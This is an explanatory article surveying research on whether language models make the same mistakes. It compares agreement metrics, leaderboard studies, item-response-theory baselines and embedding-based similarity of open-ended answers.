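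The table keeps both models at 80% accuracy and agreement when both wrong at 0.60, and changes only how many questions they miss together.

| Questions both missed | Same wrong option | Error consistency | CAPA (probabilities 0 or 1) | CWA, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Agreement when both wrong doesn't distinguish the pair with five shared misses, which is close to independent, from the pair with 20, which always fails on the same questions. It is a reasonable measure of whether two models have picked up the same misconceptions. Someone who uses one model to check another needs to know how often the checker will miss an error because it makes the same one, and CWA is closer to measuring that.

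The choice between CAPA and CWA affects the measured values more than the ranking of model pairs. Tieman and Markou calculated both on eight benchmarks with fixed answer options, and after chance correction the two rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.98.

### Two public leaderboards

Kim and colleagues also compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from Hugging Face's second Open LLM Leaderboard, most of which have ten options. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random picks. Every pair agreed more often than random picks would, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM. Agreement relative to chance was greater on Hugging Face than on HELM, where the average was 60% and the random baseline was 33%.

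The Hugging Face average overstates how alike different companies' models are, because many of the 349 models are other people's modifications of Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Two modifications of the same Qwen model will share the mistakes they inherited from it. Kim and colleagues selected the 349 from the 500 most accurate of 2,041 models, removing those without usable data and keeping all the models from major developers but at most five from any individual uploader.

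A regression helps separate family resemblance from a pair's other characteristics by estimating how much each one adds to the pair's agreement when the others are held constant. Accuracy is measured in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical distance from the models' average accuracy.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of average accuracy, different companies | 0.398 | 0.602 |
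| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | No data |
| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | +0.014 | +0.055 |
| Other model more accurate by one standard deviation | +0.013 | +0.054 |
| Extra if both are | +0.023 | +0.026 |
| Variation explained | 34% | 61% |

The Hugging Face figure of 0.398 is for pairs of models that differ in both company and architecture. It is still about three times the random level, so shared ancestry accounts for only a small part of the average agreement.

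Higher accuracy is associated with more agreement on wrong answers, and the association is stronger on HELM than on Hugging Face. For two models from different companies, the regression predicts that on HELM they would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions both get wrong if each is one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and about 52% if each is one standard deviation below. On Hugging Face, the figures are 45% and 39%. Models of similar size also agreed more than models of very different sizes.

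The effect of architecture is hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues labeled each model's architecture with the name of its code in Hugging Face's library, and most models with the Qwen label descend from Qwen itself. The 0.076 effect therefore probably reflects inherited parameters and data as well as design. Expert routing made no clear difference to a model's agreement with others, but the set contains only a few models that use it.

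The standard errors in Kim and colleagues' regression are tiny, partly because it counts 60,726 pairs as observations. Those pairs come from only 349 models, so one unusual model affects 348 pairs. Tieman and Markou found that this sort of dependence was large in their data, where characteristics of individual models accounted for 61% to 85% of the variation in how pairs ranked on shared failure. The broad pattern in the regression is convincing, but small effects, such as the 0.022 for a shared company on HELM, are less certain than they look.

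In an appendix, Kim and colleagues calculated how often two models agree when at least one of them is wrong, which is the same ratio as uncorrected CWA. For pairs from different companies, it averaged 0.24 on both leaderboards. The chance that a second model will repeat any given error is therefore much lower than the 60% agreement on HELM.

By this measure, two strong models on HELM agreed more than two weak ones (0.32 against 0.23, again at one standard deviation from the average). On Hugging Face both figures were 0.26, but accuracy may still have made a difference, because the same raw score is further above chance for a more accurate pair. If two independent models are each right 40% of the time, both will be wrong on 43% of the questions that at least one misses. At 55% accuracy, the share is 29%.

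Some pairs agreed far more often than these averages. On HELM, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both missed. This is unsurprising because Meta built the Llama 3.2 model, which also handles images, on the text-only Llama 3.1 model. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 matched on 99.87% of their shared errors.

Palmyra X v3 and Text Unicorn both missed the same 3,100 or so of HELM's 14,042 questions (about 22%), and their wrong answers differed on only about four of them. Palmyra X v3 has an accuracy of 78%, so Text Unicorn must have missed nearly every question that Palmyra X v3 missed. A common origin would explain the match, but the answers alone can't show what that origin was.

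The models in both sets are old as of October 2026. The latest date in any model name on the HELM list is October 2024, for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest OpenAI model there is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The Hugging Face set runs to about the end of 2024.

### How the questions change the answer

Smaller studies on specialised questions have found both more and less agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions, often encouraged by an attractive wrong option. The 87% seems to cover all the models that missed a question as a group, so it may not be comparable with figures for pairs of models.

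Majority voting among the 15 models also suggests that they share errors. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

*CGBench* (2025), a test of scientific reasoning for clinical genetics, is a counterexample. On one of its tasks, all the models failed on the same 74.6% of examples, but they tended to fail in different ways. The evidence that their errors differed is less direct than Kim and colleagues', because it comes from comparing how often pairs of models agreed overall with how often both were right or both were wrong.

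A random baseline of one third can also be wrong because some models prefer certain positions in a list of options. Suppose that whenever two models are wrong, each chooses option C 70% of the time and A, B and D 10% each, regardless of the question. They will give the same answer on 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 52% of the questions they both get wrong, from position preference alone.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore replaced the one-third baseline with one calculated by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions that both models in a pair had missed, then counting how often the shuffled answers matched. This preserved each model's mix of wrong letters. The study compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a group of Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. One pair agreed more often than this baseline, but not significantly, based on only 12 shared errors. The models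 were often confident in the wrong answers they shared. All four models in the study missed six of the 46 questions, which might reflect common misconceptions or flaws in the questions.

The sample is too small to show much about GPT-4.1 and Claude, but shuffling the answer options would be a useful check on larger datasets. Kim and colleagues' HELM baseline does not account for models' preferences for certain answer positions. These preferences probably have a limited effect on the 60% figure, because the correct letter varies from question to question and a model with a strong preference would get many questions wrong. A weak model may well have a strong preference, however.

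### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

In Kim and colleagues' regression, agreement rose with accuracy. Goel and colleagues tested this more directly by applying CAPA to the answers of 130 official models from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. The questions were multiple-choice and came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks chosen because language models had done poorly on them.

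They divided the models by accuracy into five equal bands of about 26. For each model, they averaged its CAPA with every other model in its band, except those from the same developer. Comparing within a band avoids pairing a very strong model with a very weak one. Excluding the developer's own models keeps similarity within a family such as Qwen from raising its members' scores, but it would not exclude related models from different developers, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Allen Institute's Tulu 3.

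Average similarity rose clearly with accuracy on both sets and within the individual question categories. CAPA subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, so the more accurate models made more similar mistakes than independent models of the same accuracy would.

The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which have been taught to follow requests as part of post-training. This fits Begin and colleagues' finding that preference training made copies of one model more consistent with each other. But it might also reflect how CAPA works, since it gives hesitant models lower similarity scores. If instruction tuning made models more decisive, their scores could rise even if they preferred the same options as before. Goel and colleagues report consistent but less clear trends with other similarity measures, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole result.

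Architecture seemed to matter less. Goel and colleagues also studied models based on Mamba, a state-space design, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make mistakes more varied. They call this analysis preliminary, but it suggests that the newer kinds of attention in the open models of 2026 will not by themselves lead those models to make different mistakes, particularly if the training data stay similar. None of these studies compared hybrid and conventional models that were otherwise trained alike, which would be the cleanest test.

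Both studies used Hugging Face's records and many of the same models, so they don't independently confirm each other. Kim and colleagues' HELM results are separate, and show a larger effect of accuracy. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on hard questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder, but Kim and colleagues list varying difficulty among the factors that neither their measure nor CAPA accounts for.

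Goel and colleagues' paper appeared in February 2025, so its models are no newer than Kim and colleagues'. The trend Goel and colleagues found also runs across weaker and stronger models available at about the same time, so it would show change over the years only if accuracy were a good stand-in for date.

### Predicting shared failures from ordinary prose

Tieman and Markou tested whether the way two newer models write could predict whether they would fail together on unrelated exams. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, about 190,000 in all, and used a file compressor to compare the responses.

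A compressor saves space by exploiting regularities in a text. After it has read one text, it can store a second more compactly if the second follows similar patterns. Let *C*(*x*) be the length of text *x* after compression, and *C*(*xy*) the compressed length of the two texts joined together. The normalised compression distance between them is

(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

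Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes when joined. The distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. It would be close to 0 if the responses were identical, and 1 if they had nothing in common, because the joined text would then need 900 bytes.

This raw distance depends partly on which characters a model uses. A model that fills its answers with asterisks and line breaks will look distant from one that writes plain paragraphs, whatever the order of the words. To separate the effect of character choice from the effect of order, Tieman and Markou randomly shuffled the bytes of each response, which keeps the number of each byte but destroys the order. They repeated this 20 times and measured the distances between the shuffled responses.

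For each prompt, they then fitted a straight line across all 703 pairs of models to predict the real distance between two models' responses from the shuffled distance. They subtracted the predicted distance from the real one to get the order-specific distance, which they averaged over the 100 prompts. A positive value means that two models' texts differ more than expected from their byte counts.

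IBM's Granite and the open model Hermes had a raw distance of 0.675, almost the same as the 0.678 between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and xAI's Grok. After the correction, the first pair scored −0.047 and the second +0.013. In the sample responses, Granite and Hermes wrote closely matching one-line titles, while GPT-5.6 and Grok expressed similar meanings at different lengths and levels of detail.

The exams were ten benchmarks, including the science test GPQA-Diamond, the school mathematics test GSM8K, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Each model answered each question five times, which gives up to 25 pairings of two models' answers per question. Counting all of them gives more weight to a model that chooses the same wrong option all five times than to one that chooses it once, a difference that a single answer would not show.

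The average chance-corrected CWA was 0.167 among the pairs with the smallest order-specific distances and 48% lower, at 0.086, among the fifth of pairs with the largest. Even the most distant pairs gave the same wrong answers more often than the baseline rate. For comparison, models A and B in the worked example would score 0.14 if the other models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time.

Similarity in meaning between two models' conversational responses did not help predict whether they would miss the same exam questions. Pairs with the most similar responses scored 0.141 on shared failure, and pairs with the least similar scored 0.139.

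Models separated by a greater compression distance tend to share fewer failures, but the relationship is weak. After allowing for both models' accuracy and the similarity of their meanings, the rank correlation between order-specific distance and shared failure averaged −0.216 over the ten benchmarks. It was negative on all ten and strongest on Humanity's Last Exam (−0.452) and GPQA-Diamond (−0.340). The average correlation accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank, so the distance would be a poor way to decide whether two particular models are safe to combine. Tieman and Markou estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole models, to account for pairs that share a model. The interval excluded zero on only four of the ten benchmarks, but the interval for the average over all ten also excluded zero, running from −0.309 to −0.122.

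The result also depends on choices in the analysis. Without the shuffled-byte correction, models with more distant texts shared slightly more failures, not fewer. The paper gives this reversal as a reason for using the corrected distance, so it is harder to treat the finding as a test of a measure fixed in advance. With meaning left out of the calculation, the correlation was −0.143 when the analysis adjusted for accuracy by rank order, but only −0.026 when it assumed a straight-line relationship. Tieman and Markou argue that the data support using ranks. Someone else should repeat the analysis on new models and benchmarks, with these choices settled beforehand.

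They interpret the order-specific distance as a sign of how much the processes behind the texts differ. They caution that it does not show what happens inside a model, and that it can reflect prompting and sampling settings as well as training. Their evidence covers only pairs, and they did not test whether a group chosen for large distances makes fewer mistakes when its members vote.

This is the most recent of the three large comparisons, published in September 2026. It includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in 2026, and older models such as GPT-4o mini and Mistral Nemo (both July 2024). The results cover the whole group, so they don't show whether the new models fail together more often than the old ones did.

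The chance correction for CWA accounts for tempting wrong options. Like the correction for error consistency, it does not account for some questions being harder than others. Differences in difficulty could therefore explain part of the 0.086 that remains between the most distant pairs.

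## Whether shared errors show more than shared difficulty

Unrelated language models might miss the same questions because some questions are hard for every model. The chance corrections in error consistency and CAPA treat every question as equally hard, so on a test that mixes easy and hard questions, they underestimate how often unrelated models will fail together. Part of the agreement that Kim et al. and Goel et al. found could therefore reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than similarity between the models.

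### How difficulty can look like similarity

Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 95% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones right, and their errors on any single question are independent. They will both be right or both be wrong on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the easy questions and 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the hard ones, or 70.5% overall. Each model is 75% accurate overall, so the agreement expected from accuracy alone is 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. Error consistency is therefore (0.705 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 0.21, all of which comes from the same questions being hard for both models.

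The formula for the correlation between repeated runs of one model, Var(*p*) / (*m*(1 − *m*)), also applies to two equally able models and gives the same false signal, 0.04/0.1875 = 0.21. The signal depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty for the models being compared, so it changes as models improve. The table applies the formula to independent pairs of increasing ability.

| Right on easy questions | Right on hard questions | Overall accuracy | Error consistency |
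|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 25% | 30% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 25% | 55% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 55% | 75% | 0.21 |
| 99% | 91% | 95% | 0.03 |

With four options, the weakest pair does little better than guessing on either kind of question, and nearly every question is easy for the strongest, so the false signal is largest in between. This matters for the finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. On the MMLU-Pro questions that Goel and colleagues used to test automated judges, Llama 3.1 70B got only 51% right. Many of the models in their study were probably in the range where better models would look more alike even if they were independent.

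Difficulty doesn't cause the same distortion in the rate at which two models agree when both are wrong, because that rate uses only questions both missed. Its baseline has a similar weakness, though, because it treats all wrong options as equally likely. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that miss it pick the most tempting one 75% of the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time. Two unrelated models would then agree on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of their shared misses, almost exactly the average that Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

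### Giving every question its own difficulty

Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, gives each test-taker an ability and each question its own parameters. In the simplest version that Jo and colleagues use, the probability that model *j* gets item *i* right is

Φ(*aᵢθⱼ* + *dᵢ*),

where *θⱼ* is the model's ability and Φ is a standard S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1.64) is 95%. The number *dᵢ* sets the question's difficulty, with higher values for easier questions. The number *aᵢ*, called discrimination, sets how much ability matters. If *aᵢ* is zero, strong and weak models do equally well.

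Both models in the worked example could have an ability of 0. With *a* = 1, the easy questions would have *d* = 1.64 and the hard ones *d* = 0.13. A model with an ability of 1 would correctly answer 99.6% of the easy questions and 87% of the hard ones.

Jo and colleagues estimate the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties by finding the values that make the models' actual answers most probable, so they infer that a question is hard from the fact that many models missed it. They then calculate a residual for each answer, which is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the fitted probability of being right. In the example, a wrong answer has a residual of −0.95 on an easy question and −0.55 on a hard one. If two models' residuals tend to be high and low on the same questions, the models agree more than their abilities and the questions' difficulty would predict. The paper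 measures monoculture as the correlation between the residuals. For the two independent models in the example, this correlation would correctly be about 0, whereas error consistency gave 0.21.

### What happened to the leaderboard findings

Jo and colleagues applied this method to 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face's leaderboard. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so HELM's 14,042 questions became 56,168 items. A model succeeds on an item if it picks a correct option or doesn't pick a wrong one. They compared four null models: the baselines from Kim and colleagues and from Goel and colleagues, and two item response theory models, one with every difficulty fixed at zero and one with difficulties that could vary.

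Excess correlation was substantial under all three null models that left out item difficulty. Allowing difficulty to vary sharply reduced the excess on both leaderboards, and for some pairs of models it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. Treating whole questions as items gave much the same result.

The 2026 critique comes partly from researchers who did the earlier work. Nikhil Garg co-wrote the paper that reported the 2025 finding, and Manish Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper on algorithmic monoculture.

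The drop is hard to interpret because treating each option as an item makes the popularity of a wrong answer part of the difficulty. If most models that miss the question about the Earth's atmosphere choose oxygen, the fitted null model predicts that many models will choose it, and two that do so no longer look unusual. But Kim and colleagues set out to measure this tendency to choose the same wrong option. The new analysis shows that popular wrong answers could account for their result, but not why those answers are popular.

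The fitting procedure also pushes the average correlation towards zero. It estimates each item's difficulty from the answers of the same models being compared, so the positive and negative residuals on an item roughly cancel out. If they cancelled exactly for 72 models, the average correlation between pairs would be about −1/71, or −0.014, however alike the models were. A low average is therefore weak evidence of independence. Individual pairs or groups can still stand out, so the pattern of correlations is more informative than their average.

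### How similar models can hide their similarity

Jo and colleagues demonstrated this problem in a second experiment, where they kept the null model fixed and changed the set of language models. They began with only the OpenAI models on HELM. These models probably share much of their design and training data, but they showed almost no excess correlation. As Jo and colleagues added models from other developers and refitted the question difficulties, excess correlation appeared among the OpenAI models.

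Suppose ten identical copies of a model all miss the same question. If the analyst has data only from the copies, the best explanation is that the question is nearly impossible. The fitted probability of a right answer is then close to 0, and so is each copy's residual (its score of 0 minus that probability), so the copies look independent. Now add 90 other models, 81 of which get the question right. If all the models have similar overall ability, the fitted probability rises to about 81%, and each copy's residual becomes about −0.81. The analyst can now see that the copies fail together on a question that most other models answer correctly.

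Jo and colleagues repeated the experiment on a task where they controlled how the models were made. They trained 57 small models to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, 15 were neural networks and two were logistic regressions. The random forests seemed uncorrelated when compared only with each other. Their similarity became visible as the researchers added the other two types, and then 25 artificial models whose successes were random and independent.

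One of the paper's theorems supports the same conclusion. It uses an index of how much the models and questions vary in the direction in which they vary least. The possible error in the fitted difficulties and abilities is proportional to one over the square root of this index, so quadrupling the index halves the possible error. The theorem applies to small deviations from the best fit and assumes that the null model has the right form.

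Two explanations remain for the HELM results. The models might be close to independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they might be so alike that HELM can't reveal their similarity. Jo and colleagues say the data can't distinguish between the two. Their argument relies on HELM containing only closed models, but their own description of the dataset says it also includes open-weight ones, and Kim and colleagues' list includes several versions of Llama. Any lack of variety must come from something else, such as similar training data.

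### A null model that explains everything

Jo and colleagues prove that a null model with enough parameters can treat language models as independent and still reproduce any pattern of right and wrong answers exactly. Their proof gives each model a separate probability of answering each question correctly, set to 1 if the model got the question right and 0 if it got it wrong. This null model only restates the answers and leaves no random variation to be correlated, so even two identical copies of a model would count as independent.

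Other null models fall between this one and a baseline that uses only accuracy. Item response theory can give each language model several abilities, perhaps one for mathematics and another for reading, and let each question depend on them in different proportions. Jo and colleagues tried up to 64 abilities, and the unexplained correlation on both leaderboards moved towards zero as they added more. They also prove that this must happen if the null models can come as close as desired to the real distribution of answers. With 64 abilities, there is nearly one for each of HELM's 72 models, so it would be surprising if much correlation remained.

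The theorem implies that a small excess correlation is weak evidence of similarity until the analyst has justified what the null model may explain. Some null models are still better than others. Including a separate ability for mathematics in the null model seems reasonable, since models can be good at mathematics for unrelated reasons. An ability that amounted to "descends from Llama" would hide the similarity the analyst wants to find.

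Jo and colleagues fitted a null model that gave each language model on Hugging Face's leaderboard two abilities. The language models formed two clusters that had little to do with overall accuracy. An analysis of their accuracy on different types of question didn't support specialisation as the explanation. The clusters lined up better with who contributed a model, which family it belonged to and how its developers built it. Jo and colleagues concluded that two abilities were too many for a fair null model on these data, and that the leaderboard therefore contains some real monoculture. On HELM, the two abilities reduced to one, which tracked accuracy.

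An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), also found family groups when it compared 37 models by how often pairs chose the same wrong option on MMLU-Pro. Anthropic's models grouped together, as did most of the Llama models, and proprietary models were broadly separate from open ones. A different clustering method gave less distinct groups, but suggested that proprietary models differed from one another much more than open models did.

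However, similarity among related models is a limited form of monoculture. Many models on Hugging Face's leaderboard are modifications of the same few originals, so clusters that follow provenance mainly show that models derived from the same original behave alike. They don't show that OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's separately trained models make the same mistakes for any reason other than the difficulty of the questions.

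### Evidence that difficulty isn't the whole story

Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on hard questions. They ranked the questions by how many models answered them correctly, split them into bands, and compared the average CAPA in each band.

This evidence is useful because questions within a band are similar in difficulty, which should remove much of the false signal in the worked example. Its strength depends on whether the correction for chance used the models' accuracy within each band or across the whole test. If it used accuracy across the whole test, models would seem too similar in the easiest band, where they nearly all answer correctly. The bands also come from the same models' answers, so they share the weakness that Jo and colleagues found on HELM. A question that every model misses because of a gap in shared training data goes into the hardest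 band.

Goel and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning on the same kinds of questions. The CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.04 for the base versions to 0.17 for the instruction-tuned versions, and the CAPA between Falcon3 and Mistral 7B rose from 0.02 to 0.16. The questions didn't become harder or easier, so the rise must come from a change in the models. Shared instruction data could be the cause, as Goel and colleagues suggest, but the tuned models may also have become more accurate or more confident, either of which can raise the score.

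Bradley's most direct evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain shared errors came from asking models to choose among answers without seeing the question. He first asked GPT-4o nine three-option reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, shuffling the options and withholding the paragraph that contained the answer. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he removed the question too and asked the model only to pick from the list of options, it still strongly preferred some of them. He gave one of these lists to seven models, and the results suggested to him that their preferences might be correlated.

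If models from different developers favour the same option when they see only the list of options, the question's difficulty cannot be the reason. The likely cause is something they learned, perhaps which phrases are common in web text. However, nine questions are a small sample and Bradley compared models on only one of them, so the experiment shows that such preferences exist but not how much they contribute to shared errors on a real exam.

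### When difficulty comes from training

A null model that accounts for question difficulty can also remove real similarity, because a question may be hard for a reason the models share. Suppose thousands of web pages attribute a quotation to the wrong author. Models trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl will probably repeat the mistake. An item response model would give the question a high difficulty, although a person with the right reference book could answer it easily.

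Separating these cases requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models, such as people's exam results. If people who know the subject also miss a question and choose the same wrong answer, the question is probably hard in itself. If they do well where models fail, the difficulty probably comes from how developers train models. None of the studies of HELM or Hugging Face's leaderboard described here makes this comparison.

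*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) uses people as a reference in a different task, choosing the important sentences in a text. Models agreed with one another several times more than they agreed with human readers, and no model agreed with readers more than a reader did. The study also included older sentence-selection methods that don't use language models, to check whether any two automatic procedures would agree with each other. Because readers faced the same texts, this design avoids estimating difficulty from the models alone. But as Jo and colleagues point out, the analyst has to decide which people to use and how varied their judgments should be. Expert editors and casual readers, for example, might produce quite different baselines.

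### Questions with the wrong answer key

Some shared errors come from mistakes in the test. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer will appear to share an error. Bradley found 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of his models missed, and measured the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer to each. He estimated that this share would be about 23% if the models had picked at random among nine wrong options. The actual shares were spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%.

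On one question, all 37 models gave the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. Bradley traced all but one of these seven cases to errors in the test, either a wrong answer key or more than one correct option, so the models had probably answered correctly in most of them. He stressed that these cases were exceptional and that most questions have a single correct answer, which the key gets right. His check covered only the most extreme cases, so it doesn't show how many of the other 153 questions that every model got wrong were also faulty.

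A modest number of bad questions can distort the scores of strong models. Suppose that two models share 1,000 real errors and choose the same wrong option on 400 of them, a rate of 40%. If both also give the true answer to 150 questions whose answer key is wrong, the apparent rate rises to 550/1,150, or 48%. The effect should grow as real errors become rarer, which also complicates comparisons of models from different years. Removing the bad questions is better than adjusting for difficulty, because a null model that treats them as very hard would remove the false agreement but still count the models' correct answers as errors.

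### Similar models with different decisions

The studies so far test whether models agree more than a null model predicts. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested two opposing accounts on 50 language models. In a strict monoculture, if one system rejects a person, the others do too. Under model multiplicity, many models are about equally accurate but disagree so much about individuals that a person's outcome depends arbitrarily on which model a decision-maker uses.

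The study tested models on six prediction tasks, with four variations of the prompt. The models included leading commercial systems and open ones with 1 billion to 141 billion parameters. The results fell between the two extremes. The models were measurably similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt also made a single model's predictions vary somewhat.

These results concern the consequences of shared errors more than their causes. An applicant whom several models reject because the application is hard to judge gains nothing from the models being statistically independent. How often someone is rejected everywhere also depends on how many systems they can try. Someone who applies to three employers has fewer chances of being accepted by a model than someone who applies to 50.

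### What a fair baseline should contain

The baselines differ in how much agreement they treat as expected.

| Baseline | Agreement that it treats as expected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among wrong options | Lucky matches on questions that both models missed | Kim and colleagues, Bradley |
| Accuracy | Also matches between independent models of the same accuracy, if all questions were equally hard | Goel and colleagues |
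| Accuracy and difficulty | Also matches on hard questions and popular wrong options | Jo and colleagues |
| Several abilities per model | Also matches from shared strengths, and possibly from shared origins | Jo and colleagues |
| People | The level of agreement with or among human readers | *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* |

Jo and colleagues recommend that researchers use theory to choose the models, questions and plausible null models, then report whether the conclusion holds for all of them. If it doesn't, researchers should look for the source of the disagreement, as Jo and colleagues did with the provenance clusters on Hugging Face's leaderboard. This advice is sensible but leaves a lot to the analyst's judgment. Jo and colleagues rejected the null model with two abilities only after seeing what the second ability captured.

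For multiple-choice tests, researchers should remove questions with faulty answer keys, then use a fair baseline that allows at least for accuracy and differences in difficulty. They should estimate difficulty from models outside the pair being compared, preferably from other developers, and check the estimate against human results where they exist. A study of rival companies should include only one or two models per family. Researchers should also report results with and without an allowance for the popularity of each wrong option, to show how much of the agreement comes from particular tempting answers.

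The right baseline also depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know whether one model will catch another's mistakes should use the raw rate of shared failure, including failures on hard questions, because the checker will miss those mistakes whatever the cause. That rate would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether shared training data made two models alike, so the researcher should remove as much of the effect of ordinary difficulty as possible.

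Free text is even harder to analyze. Jo and colleagues suggest converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning or style, then testing whether different models' lists are independent after controlling for shared factors such as topic. They don't yet know which factors to control for.

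## How similar the answers to open-ended prompts are

Most researchers who compare models' free text already convert each response into a list of numbers, as Jo and colleagues suggest. They disagree mainly about whether the baseline should be answers to unrelated prompts, answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, or text written by people.

### From text to a similarity score

The numbers come from an embedding model, which gives related texts similar lists. The usual similarity score for two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists *x* and *y*:

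cos(*x*, *y*) = Σ *x*ₖ*y*ₖ / (√Σ*x*ₖ² · √Σ*y*ₖ²).

The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If each list had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. Some papers instead report cosine distance, which is 1 minus this score.

The cosine between two answers' sentence embeddings can detect a paraphrase. "Time is a river" and "The hours flow like a stream" have almost no words in common but should score well above two unrelated sentences. However, the score also rises when two answers merely match in subject, language, length or tone. In 2021 Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant tested automatic scores against people's judgments of how varied sets of texts were. The cosine was the best automatic measure of variety in content, but it did less well than human raters, and it did worse when the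 texts' wording didn't vary along with their content.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known claim that models write alike comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). The researchers took 37,426 short English queries that people had sent to GPT-4 and used GPT-4o to select those with many possible good answers. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, has 26,070 queries. More than half ask for creative content, and others ask for ideas, explanations of concepts or speculation about hypothetical situations.

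In the main experiment, 25 models answered each of 100 of these queries 50 times, with sampling settings that left their word choices fairly random. For 79% of model-query pairs, the average similarity between the model's answers to the same query was above 0.8. Answers paired at random from the whole pool, mostly to different queries, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's qwen-max and 0.81 with GPT-4o. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the identical motto "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself" for a self-help page. Because both models came from Alibaba, the match isn't evidence that rival developers' models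 converge.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each query and picked the 50 that were most alike. On average, these came from about eight models. If each model had its own distinctive way of answering, all 50 would come from one model.

When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers formed two clusters in a two-dimensional plot, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

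### Rivers, thieves and weavers

A re-analysis from September 2026 disputes this description. The critics collected 50 metaphors about each of 12 topics from 15 models (six from Anthropic, five from OpenAI and four from Google), including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also obtained Jiang and colleagues' original answers from 43 models.

The original plot reduced each embedding to the two directions in which the answers varied most. In the critics' data, those two directions accounted for only 25% to 41% of the variation, so answers that look close together in such a plot can be far apart in the full embedding. Three clustering methods applied to the full embeddings all found many more than two groups.

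The critics then had a language model read each answer and record what it compared time to. In their own data, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. In the original data, 90.2% did, while 4.5% compared it to a thief and 3.3% to weaving. The original data contained 144 different comparisons, or 78 if one model that often answered with a long list of suggestions is excluded.

The claim about two clusters therefore looks wrong, but if nine in ten answers mention a river, the models still agree strongly on one idea. The critics don't dispute this. They point out that time was among the least varied of their twelve topics, so answers about time are weak evidence of how repetitive models are on a typical request.

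### What counts as unusually similar

The critics' more important objection is that the baseline of 0.1 to 0.2 comes from comparing answers to different prompts, such as an advertisement for a new religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two answers that stick to the same question will be more alike than that, whoever writes them.

They proposed a stricter baseline, which uses answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They separated the ideas in two ways, first by clustering the embeddings and then by having Claude Fable 5 label them from the text alone. The last row of the table gives Jiang and colleagues' figures for the same model answering the same query repeatedly.

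| Answers compared | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | Not given | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clustering) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (language-model labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, same model, any ideas | Not given | 81% | 61% |

A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea. But the original answers scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often as answers with different ideas, so some excess similarity remains.

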